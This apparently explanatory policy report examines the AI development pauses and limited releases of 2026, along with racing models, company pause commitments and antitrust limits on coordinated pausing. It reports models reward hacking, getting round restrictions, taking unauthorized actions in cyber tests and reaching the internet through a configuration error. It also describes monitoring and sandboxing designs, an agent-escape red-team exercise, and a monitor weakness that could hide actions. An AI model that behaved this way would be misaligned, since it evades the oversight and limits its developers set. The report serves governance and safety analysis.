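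The companies' clauses differ in what happens when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI can weaken its safeguards only with evidence of a careless rival, so without that evidence the safeguards stay in place. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only with evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful, so without that evidence it is free to continue. Google DeepMind's framework specifies no particular evidence, which makes its response the hardest to predict.

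OpenAI's condition also limits how far two firms can lower their safeguards in response to each other. If both follow it, neither can use the other's weaker safeguards as a reason to adopt even weaker ones. A third firm with no safeguards could still give both a reason to lower theirs considerably.

### Does a large lead make a pause easier?

Anthropic promises to pause when it is well ahead, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader facing a moderate hazard is less willing to wait when its lead is large. The difference comes mainly from how a firm profits from being ahead.

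In Gan's model, two firms compete for a single prize, and each year of lead multiplies a firm's odds of winning by 2.5. The table shows how much a six-month pause would reduce a firm's chance of winning under these assumptions if its rival doesn't slow down.

| Lead before the pause | Chance of winning without a pause | Chance of winning after a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 61% | 50% |
| 2 years | 86% | 80% |
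| 3 years | 94% | 91% |

A firm with a large lead gives up less by pausing because it will probably win anyway. The leading state in Roussel and colleagues' work pauses for a similar reason. Anthropic's condition makes sense for a firm with such a lead.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader loses profits whenever its lead shrinks, and it slows down only to reach joint pacing once the rival catches up. Anthropic's promise lets it resume as soon as its lead is no longer significant, even if no rival has caught up, so the race may continue.

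In the numerical case with a hazard of 0.8, consider a leader on the safety threshold with a lead of 0.3. Suppose 0.2 is the smallest lead that counts as significant. Its rival races throughout. If the leader also races from the start, its payoff is 0.357. If it paces until its lead falls to 0.2 and then races, its payoff is

(1 − e^(−0.6))/3 + 0.357 × e^(−0.6) = 0.346.

The first term is what the firm earns while pacing for 0.2 units of time, and the second is the value of racing afterwards. Keeping the promise lowers the firm's value by about 3 percent here. At a hazard of 1.2, the same temporary slowdown raises its payoff from 0.313 to 0.322, so it would slow down without a promise. The promise changes a profit-seeking leader's behaviour only at hazards where keeping it lowers the firm's payoff, so the firm needs another reason to keep it, such as its reputation or a sincere concern for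 safety.

The lead condition may still make sense from society's point of view if only the most capable firm creates danger, as in the two-firm model. But if every lab adds to the danger, as in Gan's model, even a lab with no lead makes everyone safer by slowing down.

Anthropic's clause about careful competitors is closer to the pacing strategy in the two-firm model. But the clause requires strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so one secretive company could prevent it from applying even if the rest were careful. The lead clause has a similar weakness. Because companies use new models internally before releasing them, Anthropic may not be able to tell whether it is still ahead.

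### Deciding that the threshold has been met

Both of Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defined in February 2026 as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April it explained that "progress" meant the overall growth of AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

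Outside experts also had trouble judging whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read her colleagues' wider investigation as showing that the threshold had now been crossed.

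On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, and that waiting for test results could mean acting too late, because the research behind those results has already happened. But a decision based on forecasts is harder to check, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing some of the relevant forecasts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

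Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to delay its work only if it also has the required evidence about its competitors. Anthropic's own plans at this point include logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and testing its models more thoroughly for dangerous goals. Anthropic did postpone training its next model later that month, but Amodei described this as a precaution.

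Anthropic is also considering a rule for the pace of research. In an October roadmap, it planned to publish a framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The idea is that rules against deploying dangerous models may not be enough if research moves too quickly.

### What a pause costs inside a company

A company that wants to keep its promise to pause also has to persuade its employees to stay. Many of them own shares, whose value depends partly on future models. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year and holds $3 million in shares. If a pause lowers the share price by a fifth, the researcher loses $600,000, or two years' salary. A competitor that hasn't paused can offer new shares with better prospects. If the researcher accepts, the competitor speeds up and the company has fewer people to work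 on safety during the pause.

Employees can also put pressure on management. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he soon returned. A board that expects a similar revolt has a reason not to declare a pause, even if the company's policy requires one.

A company can reduce these costs by preparing early. It could pay staff more in cash, buy back some of their shares before a pause, or compensate them for losses. Compensating 2,000 researchers like the one in the example would cost $1.2 billion. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. Compensating every employee and investor would cost much more.

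Money won't keep researchers who mainly want to build more capable systems from leaving during a pause. A company could assign each of them a second role in advance, such as a safety project, or offer long paid leave to those with no suitable project. The disruption may be smaller than it sounds, because people who run servers or support customers could continue their usual work. A company that already devotes a large share of its resources to safety would also expand that work more easily than one starting from almost nothing.

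Computing contracts may be a larger problem than pay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company that pauses training can use that capacity for safety research or for customers, but it still has to pay for whatever it can't use. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training, and to keep existing models available to its partners during the pause. The governance commitments in versions 3.0 and 3.4 don't include this promise.

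Share ownership also affects who could enforce a pause. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the Trust insisted on a pause, some of the people who could overrule it would have much of their wealth at stake.

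## The pauses and limited releases of 2026

In 2026 leading AI developers stopped or limited their work at least ten times, and each time the company made the decision itself. OpenAI had already released a model in steps in 2019, when it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November, smallest first, because it feared misuse.

A developer can pause or scale back work on a model at several stages. Pretraining, the first and most expensive, gives the model its basic abilities by training it on huge amounts of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks in practice environments and receives rewards for success. Companies also run models in tests, in their own research, and for customers. Many models can use tools, such as those for running code or opening web pages, and companies try to confine this activity to sandboxes, which are isolated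 computing environments. Several of the year's pauses followed incidents in which models acted outside the limits their developers intended.

The table lists the main decisions in rough date order. "Unclear" means that company statements and press reports leave the point open.

| Who decided | Observation | What stopped or narrowed | Condition for resuming or widening | Timing | Rivals' releases meanwhile |
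|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos models' skill at cyberattacks | General release of Mythos | Unclear | From April | Muse Spark |
| OpenAI | A long-running model got round its limits | Internal use of that model | New safeguards, tested on past failures | Ended some weeks before 20 July | Unclear |
| OpenAI | A security incident, then signs of dangerous cyber skills in Astra | RL training of models meant for release, and the largest RL run | Secure research systems, wider monitoring, more evidence of alignment | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Muse Glimmer, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash (test version) |
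| Anthropic | Unauthorized actions during cyber evaluations | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL environments | Better isolation and live monitoring | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | Muse Glimmer, Grok 4.6 |
| OpenAI | Astra reached the "Critical" level of cyber skill | Astra's release, then its advanced cyber functions | Confidence that it helps defenders and limits misuse | Some weeks' delay, then limits from September | Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 |
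| Meta | Safety and security concerns | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Disclosed by mid-September | Unclear |
| OpenAI | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Confidence in added safeguards | 11 days, to 1 October | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authority | Public release planned for October | Unclear | From late September | Gemini 4 Argon |
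| Google | Unclear | Early access to Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | From 30 September | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Safeguards below its new standard for the next model | Pretraining of that model, and general release of new frontier models | Satisfactory progress on safety and security | At least six weeks, from November to January | Unclear |

ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the Muse delay while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Business Today reported that Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon. A company may restrict access out of caution, because it is short of computing power, or because it wants to try a product on a few customers first. A limited release is therefore weak evidence of restraint unless the company explains what it is waiting for.

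### Stops inside the companies before the summer

The earliest steps concerned faults in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company noticed Mythos Preview was learning to collect rewards without doing its tasks as intended, which is known as reward hacking. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy of the model.

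In April it froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that ran them. Staff flagged more than a tenth of the environments as faulty, and each of these needed a repair and a new certificate before another training run could use it. This was a clear release condition, applied to each environment separately, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

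At about the same time, according to Gizmodo, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not specify the criteria in its account. By August some partners had access to Claude Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards, while ordinary customers used models with those safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5.

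OpenAI's first pause involved a model built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that during internal use, staff saw the model look for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up. The company's existing tests had not revealed this. OpenAI stopped internal use, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single actions.

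Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity. The replay is better evidence about old failures than about new ones, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to the old ones.

Anthropic's tests before release also failed. The company wrote of the year's later incidents that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A pause rule that relied only on such tests would have missed the problems that led both companies to stop, so a rule also needs triggers based on what models do in limited use.

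### OpenAI's training pause in the summer

OpenAI's summer pause consisted of several stops that ended at different times. After a security incident in July, the company immediately stopped using its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. For two weeks, it paused RL training of its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned RL run for longer, until 28 August, and some small experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

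OpenAI had set only part of the trigger for its slowdown in advance. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to the July incident and to early evidence that Astra, a model not involved in the incident, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule this out, in a statement reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

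The Critical level existed before the pause, but it is defined by what a model can do, so it doesn't determine what should happen after an incident. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face was the company affected by the July incident. A rival that read the framework in June could have expected extra protection for a Critical model, but could hardly have predicted a two-week stop to RL training.

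OpenAI could easily check some of the conditions for restarting, such as whether a training job ran in a sandbox with the new level of isolation. The condition for the largest run was much looser. OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but its posts of 18 August and 1 September give no score or list of tests that would have been enough. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the run restarted because the evidence was good or because waiting had become too expensive.

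Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of accepting a fixed delay. By that standard, two weeks is neither too short nor too long in itself. But market pressure also affects how long a company thinks is enough, and it has more influence when the standard is loose.

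OpenAI published a more exact trigger for future stops. Its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a serious security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise should pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection. Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's post of 18 August left it to staff, who may be reluctant to stop an expensive run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

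Outsiders could verify very little at the time. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later reported that their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

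### Anthropic's pause of the same weeks

Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped running its own, after models took unauthorized actions during such tests. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The company wanted time to install live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

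By the end of August both kinds of evaluation had resumed. Outside testers now had to check before each test that the sandbox was closed, tell the model exactly what it was and wasn't allowed to do, and watch it continuously. Most RL had resumed too. Some of the remaining environments needed a manual review first, and others needed a new version of the monitoring software.

Anthropic's monitor for evaluations blocks a suspicious action before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a human. This leaves less time for damage than OpenAI's half-hour windows, but a false alarm ends a legitimate test. Anthropic's restart conditions were more specific than OpenAI's condition for its largest run, but Anthropic wrote them itself and decided when it had met them.

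### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra is OpenAI's best-documented limited release, and the company had written the main trigger for it beforehand. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

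OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had reached this level. The model had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent flaws, and it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Experts then watched it break out of a well-protected web browser and gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

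These results are alarming, but someone still had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system implied success against "many" critical systems, and two careful assessors could disagree. OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August, when it could not rule out the Critical level, and confirmed that level 25 days later. Delays in testing are less dangerous when precautions require less evidence than the formal finding does.

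Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI voluntarily informed the White House of the delay. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. It kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that this group included the US government and companies in an existing trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

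Before the first release, OpenAI had to satisfy itself that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm." Its evidence included a test in which Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Separate filters and monitoring of risky accounts gave Astra further protection, so the refusal rate alone can't establish whether the release was safe.

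OpenAI also gave both models very difficult tasks and tempting opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. A model that never misbehaves in testing may still do so on rare occasions. If a model behaves well in 100 out of 100 independent tests, for example, its true rate of misbehaviour could be as high as 3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

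The condition for wider access to the cyber functions is even harder to check. OpenAI would expand access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing misuse. These aims partly conflict, because a model that refuses fewer requests is more useful to both defenders and attackers. OpenAI did not say what balance between the aims it would accept.

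Outsiders could still examine this decision better than the training pause. Once Astra was on sale, customers could test whether it refused forbidden requests, and security researchers could look for ways around its filters. They could not test the restricted functions unless OpenAI admitted them to the group. But they had no comparable way to check which training runs had stopped in August. If rivals base their own restraint on what they can observe, they will find it easier to respond to a limited release than to a pause in training.

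### The September pause and the shelved model

In September a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This pause was broader than the two-week RL pause of the summer. OpenAI resumed the work after 11 days, on 1 October.

This time OpenAI gave a fuller account of how it had tested its repairs. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's description of an exercise in which teams of AI agents tried to escape from its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in widely used software and errors in OpenAI's own services, escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet. Before it resumed training, OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its networks and improved its ability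 to shut models down.

In the statement The Tribune quotes, OpenAI also said it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This narrow assurance does not rule out a difficult way to get online unnoticed, or an easy way that the monitors would notice.

The exercise also raises doubts about the August restart. Some of the flaws were probably already present when OpenAI resumed its largest RL run, because the company found them only a few weeks later. That month it had described controls meant to prevent a single compromised program from reaching the internet, but it had only begun to implement the new requirements. A stricter release condition would have required a serious attempt to break the safeguards before the restart, with the results available to an outside assessor.

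OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the same period. It decided on 28 September to halt the rollout after researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

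OpenAI resumed training its most capable models a few days later, so it was again developing stronger models while holding one back from the public. In this situation, the deployment lag grows and rivals can no longer see how far a competitor has progressed.

### Anthropic's delay from November to January

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than it then had, according to a passage from Amodei's November essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

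This combines a minimum length with a condition. Anthropic can't start in December without breaking its word, even if the work goes quickly, but it can wait longer if the work goes badly. The weakness is again that "satisfied" has no published measure. Outsiders can count some of the effort, such as the more than 18,000 vulnerabilities Anthropic says it has fixed, but they can't tell from that how many serious flaws remain.

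The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models, as Scripps News reported. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company had postponed the full internal use of one such model, and that it would now wait 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model to develop its successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Without such internal limits, a company that paused releases could still use a powerful model immediately to speed up its own research.

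Anthropic kept working on smaller research projects. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expected these projects to recover some of the lost time, but far from all. Dozens of engineers who had been improving the models' capabilities had already moved to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were making the same move.

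Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model of competing labs, if two labs are equal, a six-week delay would lower the delayed lab's chance of winning from 50 to 47.4 percent, and an 11-day pause would lower it to 49.3 percent. By this measure, a company that accepts a pause of a few days or weeks gives its rivals little evidence that it would accept a year-long one.

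Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day Amodei published the essay. They had fallen sharply the week before, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, but the announcement didn't cause the loss that day that employees with shares might fear.

### What rivals did during the pauses

Other companies went on releasing models while OpenAI held back. Between 8 August and 2 October they released or announced at least seven, by the dates in reports from Bloomberg, Reuters, the Hindustan Times and technology news sites:

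- Meta's Muse Glimmer on 10 August
- Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's xAI, on 12 August
- a test version of V4 Flash from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 21 August
- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September
- Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September
- Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September

The last two came during OpenAI's 11-day pause, so not every rival immediately stopped releasing models when OpenAI stopped training. But this doesn't show that anyone took advantage of the pause. Seven releases in eight weeks is one every eight days on average. If releases came at random at that rate, about 75 percent of 11-day periods would contain at least one, whatever OpenAI was doing.

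Anthropic must also have trained Opus 5.5 well before OpenAI's pause, which began two days before the model's release. A release date reflects decisions a company made over the preceding months, so a rival would first react to a short pause by changing its training schedule or its use of computing power, which outsiders can't see.

Rivals often learned of the pauses late. OpenAI disclosed the two-week RL pause only after it had ended. It announced the September pause by 25 September, about five days after the pause began, but did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed on 1 October. Unless the news leaked, a competitor that had slowed down in response would have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed. Prompt notice of a restart is therefore as important to mutual restraint as notice of a stop.

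When two companies slow down together, they may be responding to the same danger instead of to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused RL work in the summer after incidents of their own. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure of its July incident prompted the investigation that uncovered Anthropic's own. That is the one documented influence between them, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it paused because OpenAI had.

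OpenAI responded to Anthropic's November delay with proposals for shared safety standards, which it did not present as a matching pause. It published them on 30 November, the same day that *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI recalled that its September stop had come at "a real competitive cost" and said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

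To find out whether one company's restraint changes another's behaviour, researchers would need to know what the other had planned beforehand. Embedded evaluators could record each company's training and release schedule before a pause becomes public, then compare it with what the company does afterwards. They would still have to separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the incident that prompted it. Anthropic's delay followed no incident, so it would be a better case to study than either of OpenAI's training pauses.

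## Coordinated pausing and competition law

Each company that paused in 2026 made its own decision, and its rivals were free to carry on. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a paper from GovAI, proposes instead that one developer's failed safety test should stop similar work at every participating company. In the United States, such an agreement between competitors might be illegal even if its only purpose is safety.

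### How the scheme works

1. **Evaluation.** Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
2. **Individual pause.** A developer whose model fails stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.
3. **Notice and joint pause.** Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
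4. **Investigation.** The developer isolates the failed model, works out why it failed, makes it safer and adds safeguards.
5. **Resumption.** Work restarts once set safety thresholds have been reached.

Unlike the six-month moratorium proposed in 2023, a coordinated pause starts with a specific finding, and each new failure starts another pause. Alaga and Schuett want pauses to be rare because they are intrusive, but leave the thresholds to later research. They suggest a stricter standard for restarting than for stopping, with harder and more varied tests. Participants could not publish the weights of frontier models, because they could not restrict access afterwards.

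The paper also leaves open what makes two models "similar". Possible measures include their design, size, training data and computing power. A narrow definition would allow rivals to develop the same dangerous capability in a slightly different model, while a broad one would stop work that poses no such danger.

### Four versions

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. The table compares them and adds the likeliest ways to cheat.

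| | Voluntary | Agreement | Shared auditor | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Developers or outsiders | Outside auditor | Shared auditor | Outside auditor |
| Who tells rivals about a failure | The developer, by publishing results | The developer | The auditor | The regulator |
| Who checks that firms pause | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | The other developers | The auditor | The regulator |
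| Who decides when to restart | Each developer | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |
| Likely ways to cheat | Use an easy test or hide a bad result | Train in secret or deny that a model is similar | Hide a model or release a different version from the one tested | The same, or lobby for weak rules |
| What cheating costs | Bad publicity | Contractual penalty and bad publicity | Liability to the auditor and bad publicity | Fines |

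Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor offers the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, though they want a legal requirement eventually. An auditor that runs the same tests everywhere leaves companies less room to choose easy tests. But it can only test the models it knows about, and companies would have to trust it with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. It must also check that the model a company releases is the same one the auditor tested. For example, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released differed from the one outsiders had examined.

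A contractual penalty, like a regulator's fine, must be larger when cheating is harder to detect. If a firm would gain $2 billion by secretly working through a pause and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $20 billion to deter it. Even then, the firm could break the contract and pay, since courts seldom force a company to do what it promised. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue and having cloud companies restrict computing power during a pause, which would make cheating harder as well as more expensive.

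### One failed test and three firms

Suppose firms A, B and C have signed a pausing agreement. An outside tester finds that A's unreleased model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A must stop training it and tell B and C, which must stop work on similar models. This process could break down at several points.

- **Before the test.** If A expects its model to fail, it may put off the test or train the model to pass without removing the capability. Secret questions and long tests that involve people make this harder.
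- **The notice.** Once A has stopped, it wants B and C to hear quickly, because they keep advancing until they do. But A could avoid stopping by concealing the result, since the agreement relies on A to tell the others.
- **Similar models.** B's model is as large as A's but learned from different data, and C's is smaller but specializes in biology. Both firms deny that their models are similar. If an arbitrator takes six weeks to decide and the pause lasts eight, B can train for three quarters of it before losing the argument.
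- **The pause itself.** B and C can't see into each other's data centres. Even if both stop their large training runs, they may improve their methods on small models and make a sudden leap afterwards. Safety research can have the same effect, because training on human feedback makes models more useful as well as safer.
- **The restart.** After two months B and C are ready, but A hasn't fixed its model. If a majority decides, B and C can restart and leave A behind. If the decision must be unanimous, A can make them wait.

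A fourth developer that hasn't signed could also keep developing its models throughout the pause. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought Chinese companies were too far behind to catch up during a pause. By 2026 Just Security put Chinese labs only months behind US companies, which makes that argument less convincing.

The three firms could fix some of these weaknesses with closer inspection, heavier penalties and a more precise contract. But these changes would also make it easier for a court to find an illegal agreement.

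### Why US law may forbid a joint pause

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements, bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat some, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without hearing the justification.

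Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could see a joint pause as an output restriction, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. Cement makers that agreed to close their factories for a month would be doing much the same thing.

Safety might not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. AI companies that defended a coordinated pause by saying that competition between them was too dangerous would be making a similar argument.

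Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees some room to distinguish AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. Felstead adds that courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when they have little experience of an arrangement, or when an industry needs some agreement to offer its product at all, as sports teams do when they agree on the rules of the game. AI companies can sell models without agreeing to pause, so they would have to rely mainly on the novelty of the arrangement.

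The legal risk differs between the four versions:

- **Voluntary pausing** carries little risk, because a company that decides alone has made no agreement.
- **A pausing agreement** carries the most, because competitors promise each other to limit what they develop and supply.
- **A shared auditor** falls in between. Each firm signs only with the auditor, but one firm's failure still stops another's work. Objective tests that leave the auditor no discretion would help the defence.
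- **A legal requirement** carries no antitrust risk, because firms that obey a law are not conspiring.

Alaga and Schuett were more optimistic about separate agreements with a third party. They suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could require its members to promise to pause. They imagined that this would avoid the antitrust problem, but noted that they were not antitrust experts. Felstead's point about the shared auditor applies here too, because each member would know that the others had made the same promise.

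Firms could also promise independently to pause, without discussing it with each other. This is legally safer, but it gives each firm less assurance that its rivals will pause too. The notices, inspections and penalties that make a joint pause believable are also evidence of an agreement.

The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. If a court found that a six-month pause had cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month each, the damages would be $240 million, tripled to $720 million.

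CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that four paying subscribers sued on 18 September 2026 on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim that the companies reached an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly agreed with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Huamani's (2026) *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

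The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies did more than express similar views. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination between rivals as an agreement under Section 1. But a company's lawyers might advise it not to answer a competitor's public offer to slow down.

### Exemptions, guidance and legislation

Several existing or proposed measures could reduce the risk, most of them surveyed in Felstead's longer paper.

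| Measure | What it offers | Weakness for a joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment for joint research, and a way to avoid triple damages | Excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product |
| New exemption modelled on a 2015 cybersecurity law | Protection for sharing information about risks | Probably wouldn't cover a promise to stop work |
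| DOJ and FTC guidelines | A general account of how the agencies judge cooperation | Private plaintiffs can still sue |
| DOJ business review letter | The department's view of one specific plan | The DOJ may decline to give a view, or change it later |
| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A defence for firms in voluntary agreements made for national defence | The president has to approve the arrangement |
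| Law requiring a pause | No need for an agreement between firms | Congress has to pass it |

Felstead proposes amending the 1993 research act to allow pauses that follow narrowly defined safety triggers, last for a limited time, and are open to review. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill, similar to the cybersecurity exemption, that would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. The bill would cover A's warning to B and C in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, but probably not their agreement to stop.

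Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also finds that existing law offers only partial protection. The law firm warns that companies would have to consider trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders too.

Until December 2024, DOJ and FTC guidelines presumed some collaborations lawful. A collaboration could qualify if its members' combined market share was no more than 20 percent. Joint research could also qualify if at least three independent research efforts could replace the collaboration's. A pause works only if most of the leading developers join, so it would probably fail both tests.

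In 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a US think tank, asked for clear protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, recommended protecting joint research by firms with a combined share of up to 25 percent. That limit would still be too low to cover an industry-wide pause.

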